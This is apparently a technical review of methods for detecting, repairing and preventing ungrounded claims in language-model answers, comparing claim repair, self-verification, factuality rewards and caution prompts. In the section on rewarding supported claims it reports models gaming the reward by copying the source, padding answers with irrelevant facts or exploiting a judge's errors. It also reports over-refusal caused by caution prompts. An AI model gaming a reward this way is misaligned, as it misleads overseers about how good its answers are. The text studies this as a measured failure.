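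A more expensive judge can save money if it raises fewer false alarms. Reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% would save about $1.30 of review time per answer. Moving from GPT-6.1 Sol to Claude Fable 5.2 adds only nine cents, though a higher price doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms.

Finding each error costs much more when errors are rare. The better version of the customer support agent described at the start made unsupported claims in 0.6% of its answers. If each answer had ten claims, the same judge, which caught 80% of errors, would find about five of the six bad answers in every 1,000 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. At 50 cents per review, each error found would cost about $100. That could be reasonable for advice about drug doses but would be hard to justify for questions about opening hours.

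## Correcting or removing flagged claims

The evidence only partly supports the procedure's sixth premise, that a program can repair flagged claims without much loss. Rewriting a flagged claim using the source preserves more of the answer than deleting the claim. But judges also flag many grounded claims, and automatic repair can turn those into errors.

### Five ways to handle a flag

The table shows five options applied first to "It now opens all weekend" and then to "The clinic opened in 2019 with two doctors", which the judge wrongly flags.

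| Option | Correct flag | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Show the flag | The reader sees a warning next to the source's line about Sundays. | The reader checks a sound sentence and ignores the warning. |
| Delete the claim | The Sunday error disappears, but so does the Saturday opening. | The answer loses the year and the number of doctors. |
| Rewrite it from the source | "It now opens on Saturdays." | The sentence stays right at best, and at worst gains an error. |
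| Generate a new answer | The hours may be right this time, but every sentence needs a new check. | A different answer, possibly a worse one, replaces a good sentence. |
| Withhold the answer | The user also loses the three supported claims. | The user loses all the supported claims for no reason. |

Showing readers the flag is the only option that never damages the text, but it takes up their time. Deleting a claim adds no new statements, but it can damage the remaining text. Without its first sentence, the clinic answer would begin "It hired a third doctor" and never mention a clinic. Deleting a wrongly flagged exception, such as "except for patients with kidney disease", could make medical advice dangerous.

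Asking a model to answer again helps only if the second attempt has something the first lacked. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) makes this point about models that retry without the correct reference value. If the model never learned an obscure fact, its chance of getting it right on a retry is close to zero. The odds are better if it misread a source, especially when the new request includes the failed claim and the relevant passage.

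### Deletion compared with rewriting

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried three kinds of repair on the same 916 answers from RAGTruth, all of which a trained detector had flagged. A program split the answers into 7,926 claims, and the judge, Qwen2.5-32B, failed 3,014 of them. The three repairs were:

- Deletion, which removed every failed claim.
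- Replacement, which swapped the claim for the most similar piece of source text, or deleted it if the new text failed a second check.
- Rewriting, in which a smaller model corrected the claim. If the result failed the second check, the program tried replacement and then deletion.

The second check rejected new text that contained names, numbers or dates missing from the source, or that the judge still found unsupported. Three models then looked for ungrounded text in the repaired answers. Some of these figures are calculated from the paper's other results.

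| | Original | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | 74.8% | 80.1% |
| Answers with ungrounded text, according to Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| According to Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| According to Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Rewriting kept the most text and deletion left the fewest errors.

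One answer claimed that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacement worked badly in another case, turning a claim about a restaurant's classy ambiance into a complaint about its menu. This result is still a success by the measure of how much text is kept.

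Even the rewriting method deleted more often than it rewrote. Of the 3,014 failed claims, it rewrote 913, replaced 459 and deleted 1,642.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Among the claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to human labels, only 40% of those the judge flagged had been marked as errors by annotators. The program also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers in which annotators had found no errors. Deleting flagged claims removed about a quarter of the text in these answers, and rewriting them removed about a tenth.

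Some of those edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed. The models that scored the repairs were also unreliable, so their scores can't show whether this happened. Before any repair, Qwen found ungrounded text in 74% of the answers that people had marked as clean. All three models ranked the repairs in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. No one asked readers which version they preferred.

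### When corrections add errors

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* gives a formula for the share of claims that are wrong after correction:

e₁ = e₀ × (1 − r × p) + (1 − e₀) × f × b

Here e₀ is the share of claims that are wrong before correction, r is the judge's recall, p is the chance that a repair succeeds, f is the false alarm rate, and b is the chance that rewriting a correct claim makes it wrong.

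The judge in the earlier example catches 40 of the 50 ungrounded claims in every 1,000 and wrongly flags 95 grounded ones. If 70% of repairs succeed, 28 errors are fixed and 22 remain. If rewriting spoils 10% of the wrongly flagged claims, it adds about 10 errors, for a total of 32. If it spoils 30%, it adds about 28, and the answers are no better than before.

A developer should run the rewriter on claims known to be grounded and count how many it makes worse. It would probably help to let the rewriter leave a claim unchanged if the source supports it, which CoNLI's rewriting prompt doesn't allow.

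The cardiology system that Masimov and colleagues tested rewrote rejected claims and checked them again, and between 96.2% and 98.8% of the final answers contained no flagged claims. But an audit of individual cases found that the system had properly corrected 38 of the 59 cases with a real error. In eight it only narrowed the claim, in six the error remained, and in four the correction did harm. In 15 other cases, the judge rejected a correct claim and the rewrite made it wrong.

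The system also weakened 11 claims that were medically defensible but had no support in its guidelines, until the judge no longer flagged them. This is safe, but it makes the answer less informative. Of the rejected claims, 49 were real errors that remained in the final answers, and corrections had introduced 17 of them.

### RARR and small edits

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, tried to limit this damage by editing as little as possible. RARR handles text that has no given source, so it first has to find evidence:

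1. A language model writes questions that cover the claims in the text.
2. A program searches the web for each question and keeps the most relevant passage.
3. The model works out how the text and the passage would each answer the question, and compares the two answers.
4. If they disagree, the model edits the text to match the passage. The program rejects very large edits.

Gao and colleagues measured support as the share of sentences that people judged fully supported by the evidence. Their preservation score is zero if an edit changes the text's intended meaning, and otherwise falls as more characters change. The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier trained editor, on both measures.

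| Text | EFEC support | EFEC preservation | RARR support | RARR preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 35.4% → 48.3% | 10.4% | 35.4% → 43.4% | 83.1% |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5% → 51.7% | 3.8% | 24.5% → 31.5% | 84.6% |
| Dialogue | 13.2% → 48.7% | 23.7% | 13.2% → 28.3% | 78.1% |

EFEC often reduced a passage to one sentence, which is easier to support. RARR kept most of the text but left most sentences without full support. A better result is possible, because when the researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until they judged everything supported, the preservation score was still 88%.

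RARR's comparison step prevents some needless edits. Without it, the model changed a statement that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. It replaced ocean currents with ballast water, because the retrieved passage described ballast water as a major route for non-native marine species.

The comparison did not prevent other mistakes. A page about watching an old series on MeTV led RARR to replace the original broadcaster, NBC, with MeTV. In another case, RARR correctly changed the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. Repairing one claim can make the next one wrong, so the whole answer needs to be checked again after repairs.

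RARR also tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, since it edits a claim only when the evidence disagrees with it. That is a poor rule for grounding, where neutral claims also fail. For example, RARR could leave "because demand had grown" in the clinic answer.

### Chain-of-Verification

Chain-of-Verification, or CoVe, is the best-known relative of these methods, but it uses no source at all. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, have one model do everything:

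1. It drafts an answer.
2. It plans questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft to fit the answers.

In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model then generates a question about where Clinton was born, answers "Chicago", and removes her name from the final list.

This can work because a model may answer a short question correctly even if it gets the same fact wrong in a longer answer. When asked to list people of a certain profession from a certain city, Llama 65B got only about 17% of the names in its drafts right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Open questions such as "Where was she born?" also worked better than yes-or-no questions, where models tend to agree with whatever the question suggests.

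If the draft is in the prompt when the model answers the checking questions, the model may repeat the draft's mistakes. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore tested versions that hide the draft during this step. The table shows the results on biographies. FActScore is the percentage of facts that an automatic checker finds supported.

| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 |
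| Questions planned and answered in one prompt | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Each question answered separately, without the draft | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| The same, plus a step that compares each answer with the draft | 71.4 | 12.3 |

Answering the questions separately added 2.9 points, and the explicit comparison added another 7.7. Hiding the draft helped more on the lists of people. Precision there rose from 0.29 to 0.36 when the model answered all the questions together in a new prompt, but only to 0.32 when each question had its own prompt.

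Revision also removes correct facts. On the lists, the best version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third. Revision worked better on the biographies. Judging by the scores, the best version removed, on average, nearly four unsupported facts and about half a supported fact from each biography.

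CoVe cannot replace checking against a source. If it planned the question "Is the clinic open on Sundays?", the model would have to answer from memory, which probably contains nothing about this clinic. It could also "correct" a grounded claim that conflicts with its memory, or keep a true claim that the source never mentions. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that CoVe may confirm wrong answers in specialized fields, where the model lacks the necessary knowledge. Adding the source to the prompt for each checking question would avoid this, but it would turn CoVe into a source check in question form.

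### Training a model to check itself

CoVe needs several prompts for every answer. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, train a model to run a similar check by itself. Their method, VeriFY, builds a written record of a check for each training question:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model writes a second question that tests the answer, for example by rephrasing the original.
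3. The first model answers the second question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the second question and its answer in the prompt.
5. The larger model decides whether the first and last answers to the original question agree. If they do, the record ends with the answer. If not, it ends with a refusal.

Altinisik and colleagues keep a record only if its answers agree and the first is right, or its answers disagree and the first is wrong. The model then learns to write such a record before it replies. Some records contain wrong answers, and training on all the text could teach the model those errors, so VeriFY leaves the wrong answers in the record but does not train the model to reproduce them.

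On trivia questions, this cut Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 9.7%, while its correct answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. Training the same model to refuse questions it had got wrong reduced wrong answers further, to 6.9%, but also reduced correct answers to 64.3%.

Leaving the wrong answers out of training may mostly make a model less likely to refuse. Compared with training on the full records, it increased correct answers in all eight models tested, but also increased wrong answers in five. The records also don't transfer well between model families. Gemma 2 9B almost never refused after training on records from a Qwen model.

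VeriFY shares CoVe's main limitation, which is that the model checks its answers only against its own knowledge. The tests used short factual questions, and the model learned to refuse doubtful ones rather than to repair a long answer.

### Rewarding supported claims

Training can also use the verdicts on claims directly. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write four answers to each training question. A faster version of VeriScore split the answers into claims and checked them against web pages. Training then favored the answers that scored above the average of the four. For an answer with T claims, of which F had support, the score was

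reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × q

The first term rewards a high share of supported claims. Adding 1 to T discourages very short answers. One supported claim out of one scores 0.50, while 50 out of 50 score 0.98. The second term rewards detail. In the third term, q is 1 if a model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 if not. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count.

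Chen and colleagues tried several combinations. In the last column, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the original.

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

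The reward that led to the most support also led to the least useful answers. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Including the preference term mostly solved this problem and reduced support only slightly, but no human checked the results.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this method and four others. On biographies, the share of supported claims rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. They used a tenth of the training steps and updated only a small set of added weights, so this isn't a fair test of the full method.

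They confirmed that the reward gives credit for irrelevant facts. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained supported claims that didn't address the request. But the figure was between 36% and 46% for all the methods that gave long answers, so this reward was not clearly the cause. Another method in the comparison had the highest share of supported claims on biographies, but its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims each.

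When the evidence is a given source, a model can raise its score even more easily by copying from it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that a reward for supported sentences raised the share of copied text in Qwen3.5-9B's answers from 38.8% to 72.8%, while the answers shrank from 74 words to 14. Asked how the clinic had grown, such a model could get full marks for "It stays closed on Sundays," which the source supports but which doesn't answer the question.

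Simply penalizing copying led the model to take other shortcuts. The paper instead gives credit only for supported sentences that the model writes itself. Two judge models rated the resulting answers about as good as the original model's, and better than those from models trained with the other rewards.

Rewards for individual steps have similar weaknesses. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), rewarding each faithful sentence of reasoning led a model to write correct sentences that added no information, so the method also penalizes those. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) sets a minimum score for every claim, so that well-supported claims can't offset an invented one.

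Training can also teach a model to exploit the judge's mistakes. If a judge regularly accepts unsupported claims about causes, the model may learn to include more of them. Chen and colleagues used different models for the reward and the final test, which makes this easier to detect unless both sets of models make the same mistakes.

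## Instructing the model to be cautious, compared with checking its claims

There is serious evidence against the seventh premise, that instructing a model to be cautious would work less well than checking its claims. In several tests, adding one or two sentences of instruction stopped most of a model's ungrounded answers with almost no downside. But instructions can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. Their effect varies a lot with the wording, and they do little about errors the model doesn't detect.

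### Four kinds of instruction

Caution instructions differ in what the model has to judge before it answers:

| Instruction | Sample wording | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the source | "Answer from the note below and add nothing from elsewhere." | Whether each statement comes from the note |
| Decline if unsure | "If you don't know the answer, reply 'I don't know'." | Whether it knows the answer |
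| Answer only above a stated confidence | "Answer only if you are more than 75% confident. A wrong answer costs 3 points, a right one earns 1, and 'I don't know' earns 0." | How likely its answer is to be right |
| Quote the supporting passage | "After each statement, quote the sentence in the note that supports it." | Which sentence supports the statement |

The first instruction directly addresses grounding. In Mohammadi's small test, adding one instruction to keep to the reference material stopped nearly all of the gap-filling, which is evidence that this kind of instruction works.

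The second and third instructions concern whether an answer is correct, not whether the source supports it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used similar wording to test 11 models on mathematics, science and medical questions. A model can be confident and correct about a Nobel laureate whom the source never mentions, so neither instruction would stop it from adding the name. A developer who wants grounded answers should tie the condition to the source, for example "If the note doesn't answer the question, reply that it doesn't."

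Asking a model for quotations lets a program confirm that the quoted words are in the source, but those words may not support the claim. For example, a model could state that the clinic hired a third doctor because demand had grown, and quote "Demand grew in 2021" as support. Those words are in the note, but they don't give a reason for the hire.

The wording should also allow partial answers. If a user asks when and why the clinic hired its third doctor, and the note gives only the year, a model with a blanket instruction to decline might refuse the whole question.

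### Declining and hedging

Suppose that a user asks only why the clinic hired a third doctor. A cautious model could reply in at least three ways:

- "The note doesn't give a reason."
- "It was probably because demand had grown."
- "It was because demand had grown, but please confirm this with the clinic."

Only the first reply leaves out the ungrounded claim. The second weakens it, and the third keeps it and adds a warning. A study that counts any sign of doubt as abstention would credit all three.

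Published tests differ on what counts as abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines it as not answering a question directly, but also counts caveats and partial answers. A judge model applying this definition was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) counts abstentions in two ways. For one reasoning model, a grader that considered the whole reply found abstention in 20% of cases, while a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence found it in 1%.

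Hedging also makes claims harder to check. If the splitter drops "probably" from the second reply, the judge should flag the claim. If the splitter keeps the word, the judge has to assess whether the source makes the reason probable, and a lenient judge could accept the claim.

It is therefore better to tell a model to leave out unsupported statements than to soften them. Some prompts include both instructions. One prompt in Huang, Zhang and Yu (2026), *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tells a model not to mention anything it is unsure of and, two rules later, to use words like "likely" for anything uncertain. The paper calls this prompt neutral and uses it as a control, but it is a caution instruction.

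### Why an instruction is cheap and what it relies on

For 1,000 answers with GPT-6.1 Sol, a 40-token instruction adds about eight cents, while checking 30 claims per answer adds about $31, even if a single call checks all the claims in an answer. The instruction needs no extra calls, and the answer can still stream to the user as the model writes it.

Instructing the model to be cautious takes little extra computation because the model that writes the answer also checks whether it has support. The model can fail to detect that it lacks support, or detect this and fail to act on it.

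In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model handled each attempt separately, but a program that compared them could have detected the problem.

In other cases the model seems to detect the problem but answers anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish, to some extent, solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

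Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because of how developers test them. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is the better choice however small the chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". Models tuned to do well on such tests learn to guess, and an instruction to be cautious has to overcome that tendency.

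An instruction to decline if unsure would not apply to errors that a model makes with confidence. For example, a model may confidently infer from the dates that the clinic hired a doctor because of growing demand. A separate judge is more likely to catch this error because it receives the claim alone and has to look for support, though it may make the same inference.

### How well instructions work alone

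*Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested a caution prompt on 300 medical case descriptions that doctors had validated. Each description included one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a condition that doesn't exist. An answer counted as an error if it elaborated on the invented detail. The caution prompt lowered the average error rate of six models from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Making the models' output less random had no significant effect.

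*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on GPT-5, found a much larger effect. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs without a caution prompt and in 7.67% with one. It did worse than GPT-4o without the prompt but much better with it. This may be because GPT-5 follows instructions more closely, in which case caution prompts could become more effective as models improve.

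Every case contained an invented detail, so the error rates can't show whether the prompt also led the models to treat genuine details as doubtful.

The task also differs from an ordinary grounding check because the false detail was in the text the model received. If that text is the source, a judge would accept any claim that merely repeats the detail and could reject only what the model added about it. Instructing the model to be cautious can lead it to flag possible errors in the source, which checking claims against that source cannot do.

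*AbstentionBench* covers a much wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, for example because they rest on a false assumption or leave out essential information. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight given for the dog. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing such situations made models decline more of these questions without significantly raising the share of refusals that were wrong.

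They still doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. A developer may not care about that ability if the model declines the right questions. The more practical worry is that the prompt described the kinds of questions in the benchmark, so it may work less well on kinds it doesn't mention.

Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and the 8-billion and 405-billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 differed little. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at declining, on average, across the two tested. When a mathematics problem lacked necessary information, these models often invented it. This could be a serious problem because most leading models now reason before they answer. However, the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer training may have reduced the problem.

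### Asking for a level of confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state how confident a model should be before it answers. For a target t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

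The proposal is for evaluation, but developers could use the same wording to set how confident a model should be before answering, such as 50% in a trivia game and 95% in medical advice. This would work only if models declined more questions as the target rose.

The 2025 paper did not test whether they do. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues later tried four leading models, which did decline more often at higher targets. At targets of 75% and 90%, however, all four still scored worse than a model that declined every question.

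Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. Yet on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, models kept answering almost every question. At penalties of 10 or more, all ten models in the results would have done better by declining every question. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

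Applying the rule outside the model worked better. The models output a confidence level with each answer, and a program withheld any answer whose confidence was below the required level. On a scale where declining every question scores 0, this raised GPT-5-nano's score from −0.69 to just below 0 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their own uncertainty but don't use those estimates. That seems to overstate the models' ability on this exam, where they were poor at both. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% and differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points. It was the newest model tested, released in December 2025, and later models may do better.

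Moon's experiments help separate the effect of the target from the effect of the wording. They tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 short factual questions, with no source. The table shows the average share of questions the models declined to answer.

| Prompt | No target | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Target and a line allowing only an answer or "I abstain" | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

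The extra line made a large difference, but raising the target from 50% to 90% did not shift the results in the intended direction. With other wordings of the 75% rule, the models declined between 10% and 35% of questions. When given permission to abstain but no target, they declined 55%.

The models didn't follow the target even when Moon gave them the probability that an answer was right and they only had to compare it with the target. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the target, they averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better here, at 0.46 and 0.31. But with real questions and the "I abstain" line, raising the target from 50% to 90% increased the share of questions they declined by only about three percentage points.

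Declining so often also loses many right answers. With a target of 50% and the extra line, the models gave about six right answers and one wrong answer per 100 questions. Moon compared this with a program that estimated how likely each answer was to be right and withheld those below the target. Each model first answered every question and then, in a new conversation, judged whether its answer was correct. The program adjusted these judgments using labelled examples. It let through about 33 right answers and 13 wrong ones per 100 questions. That is better if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

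At 75%, the two methods scored about the same. When the labelled examples came from a different set of questions, the program could do worse than the instruction, so it needs examples that resemble the questions it will be used on.

Wording that works for one model can fail for another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a threshold prompt that worked for GPT-4o but had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which declined under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases to find wording that worked. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

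Training has not reliably solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier training method left models' hallucination rates nearly the same whatever the target. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow targets, and with a 75% target it answered only 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered to more than 93%. Developers should test a caution instruction again after any change to the prompt, even one that seems to affect only style.

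### What a fair comparison needs

None of these studies compares a caution instruction with an NLI check on the same questions. A researcher could do so by having one model answer a set of questions with a plain prompt and again with a caution instruction, then running the check on both sets of answers. This would give results for the instruction alone, the check alone, and the two together.

A comparison would need to measure how many ungrounded claims reach the reader, how much supported content is lost, and what resources each method uses, including the time people spend reviewing flagged claims. Measuring only the share of remaining claims that have support would not be enough, because a system can raise that share by declining to answer nearly every question.

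The mix of questions in a test should match real use. An instruction to decline helps mainly on questions the source doesn't answer and hurts mainly on questions it does, so a test made up mostly of unanswerable questions will favor the instruction.

The final scoring also needs people or a model that was not used in the check, because the check's judge has already approved the claims that remain.

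### An instruction compared with an external gate

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, meets some of these conditions. The study compares a plain prompt, an instruction to abstain if the evidence is insufficient, an external gate that can block an answer, and the instruction and gate together. Each was tried on the same 50 questions, in five groups of ten:

- questions that the supplied text answers;
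- questions that it doesn't answer;
- questions on which two sources contradict each other;
- questions with text on the right topic but without the answer;
- unanswerable questions with a demand for a confident answer.

A model should answer only the first group. The gate measures three things on a scale from 0 to 1: how well three answers to the same question agree (A), how much the answer's wording stays the same when the question is rephrased (P), and what share of the answer's main words appear in the supplied text (C). It then calculates

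support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

and blocks the answer if the result is above 0.55. This is not NLI, because nothing in the formula tests whether the text entails the answer.

The table shows how many of the 50 questions got an ungrounded answer, and how many of the ten answerable ones GPT-4o answered correctly.

| | Plain prompt | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ungrounded answers | 15 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
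| GPT-4o mini, ungrounded answers | 19 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ungrounded answers | 25 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, correct answers out of ten | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The instruction stopped far more ungrounded answers than the gate, but it made GPT-4o decline one question it could have answered. Adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing for GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini in this test.

Hintsanen concludes that neither the instruction nor the gate is enough alone. The results for the two better models don't support that, since the instruction removed every ungrounded answer and the gate did not recover the one good answer that was lost. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, combining the two removed only one more ungrounded answer than the instruction alone.

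Most of the gate's failures came from contradictory sources, where it let through seven of GPT-4o's ten answers. The instruction to be cautious stopped all of them. A model that picks one source and sticks to it can score well on all three measures. For example, values of 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26 give a deficit of 0.54, which is just low enough to pass. An NLI judge that accepts support from any passage would also pass such an answer.

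A second test used 100 questions with no supplied text, so the right response was always to abstain. The instruction stopped all of GPT-4o's answers but only 62 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, while the gate stopped 99 of GPT-4o's and all 100 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. This is a weak test of the gate, because a program that refused every question without a source would have done just as well. C is always 0 without a text, so an answer can pass only if A and P add up to at least 1.35 out of 2.

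The same test also shows how much results can vary between runs. The combined system blocks an answer if either part does, so it should never let through more answers than the instruction alone. But it let through two of GPT-4o mini's answers, while the instruction alone let through none. A difference of one or two questions is therefore weak evidence that one method works better than another.

The better method also depends on the mix of questions. In the 50-question test, GPT-4o with the instruction gave nine good answers and no ungrounded ones, while the gate let through ten good answers and nine ungrounded ones. On these results, the gate is better only if the benefit of a good answer is more than nine times the harm of an ungrounded one.

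But 40 of those 50 questions had no proper answer. If 900 of every 1,000 questions did have one, and the rates stayed the same, the instruction would lose 90 good answers, while the gate would lose none and let through about 22 ungrounded ones. The instruction would therefore lose about four good answers for each extra ungrounded answer it prevented.

That estimate depends on one wrongly declined question out of ten, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. All three models were also old and from one company, and Hintsanen tried only one wording of the instruction. Still, the test shows that a caution instruction can beat an external method that takes much more computation. The combined system needs about 22 model calls per question.

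### When a model checks itself

Some prompts tell a model to check its own answer before giving it. In an elaborate version called Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, tests it with questions and then revises it. In one of Dhuliawala and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 70B Chat listed people by profession and city, and 12% of the names were right. Telling the model to think step by step lowered this to 8%, while the best version of Chain-of-Verification raised it to 36%.

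This comparison is weak evidence about caution instructions, because neither simple prompt told the model to leave out names it was unsure of. The models also differed. Chain-of-Verification ran on Llama 65B with worked examples in the prompt, and even its first drafts were better than the answers from the simple prompts.

A shorter self-check can do as much harm as good. Huang and colleagues tested one on LLaVA-1.5, an old 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model had to decide whether an object was in a picture, which served as the source. The prompt told it to verify that it could see the object and not to guess. The table shows how many of its answers changed.

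| Questions | Number | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 2,910 | 88 | 89 | −1 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 113 | 91 | 22 |
| Hardest | 3,000 | 198 | 92 | 106 |

On the easiest questions, the prompt switched 177 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the overall score hardly changed. The prompt mainly made the model answer "yes" less often. On the hardest questions, the model claimed fewer objects that weren't there, which raised the precision of its "yes" answers from 0.75 to 0.82, but it also missed more objects that were present, which lowered recall from 0.90 to 0.84.

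The number of broken answers stayed about the same at every level, while the number of fixed answers grew with the number of errors available to fix. If a share e of answers is wrong, and a prompt fixes a share x of the wrong answers and breaks a share b of the right ones, it helps only if

e × x > (1 − e) × b

A prompt that fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 4% of right ones helps only if more than about 12% of the answers were wrong to begin with, so a self-checking prompt could make an already accurate system worse.

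Huang and colleagues tried to avoid this by using the prompt only when the model seemed uncertain, on 5% to 7% of questions. On the easiest questions, this raised F1 slightly, from 0.896 to 0.899, while using the prompt every time lowered it to 0.889. On the hardest questions, the selective method lost most of the benefit, with an F1 of 0.812 compared with 0.827 for using the prompt every time.

Much larger text models may turn fewer correct answers into wrong ones, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. But any self-checking prompt can cause the same problem, and an average score can hide it, so developers should count corrected answers and newly wrong answers separately.

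### Using an instruction and a check together

Instructing a model to be cautious can stop it from filling a gap that it detects, such as a question that the source doesn't address. Checking its claims against the source can catch a misreading even when the model's confidence was high, and it shows the reader which claim is in doubt.

Instructing the model to be cautious and checking its claims can also interfere with each other. If a cautious model correctly replies that the note gives no reason for the hire, no sentence in the note entails that claim, so a simple judge may label it neutral and flag it. The program should check such statements separately, by searching the source for the information that the model reported missing.

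An instruction that works well also lowers the share of flags that are correct. The judge in the earlier example flagged 40 of 50 ungrounded claims, along with 95 grounded ones, so nearly one flag in three was correct. Suppose an instruction prevents 40 of the 50 ungrounded claims and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The same judge then catches eight of the remaining ten and still flags the 95 grounded claims, so only about one flag in 13 is correct. The answers are better, but reviewers must check 103 flags to find eight errors, where before they checked 135 to find 40. The errors that remain may also be harder to detect.

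It therefore makes sense to add the instruction first, since this takes little effort, and measure how many ungrounded claims remain before adding a check. The test questions should include some that the source answers, to show how often the model declines without good reason. A check is then worth adding if the remaining errors could do serious harm, as in medical or legal advice, and someone will review the claims it flags.

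An instruction alone is probably enough if answers are short, errors do little harm, and the main risk is that users ask about things the source doesn't cover. A chatbot that answers questions about a clinic's opening hours is a good example, as long as tests show that its model follows the instruction.

Using a check alone makes sense for text that already exists, such as an archive of old answers, or for the output of a product whose prompt the developer can't change. It may also be better when the source nearly always contains the answer and needless refusals would hurt users a lot. The developer can then keep the original prompt and have the check flag doubtful claims without removing them.
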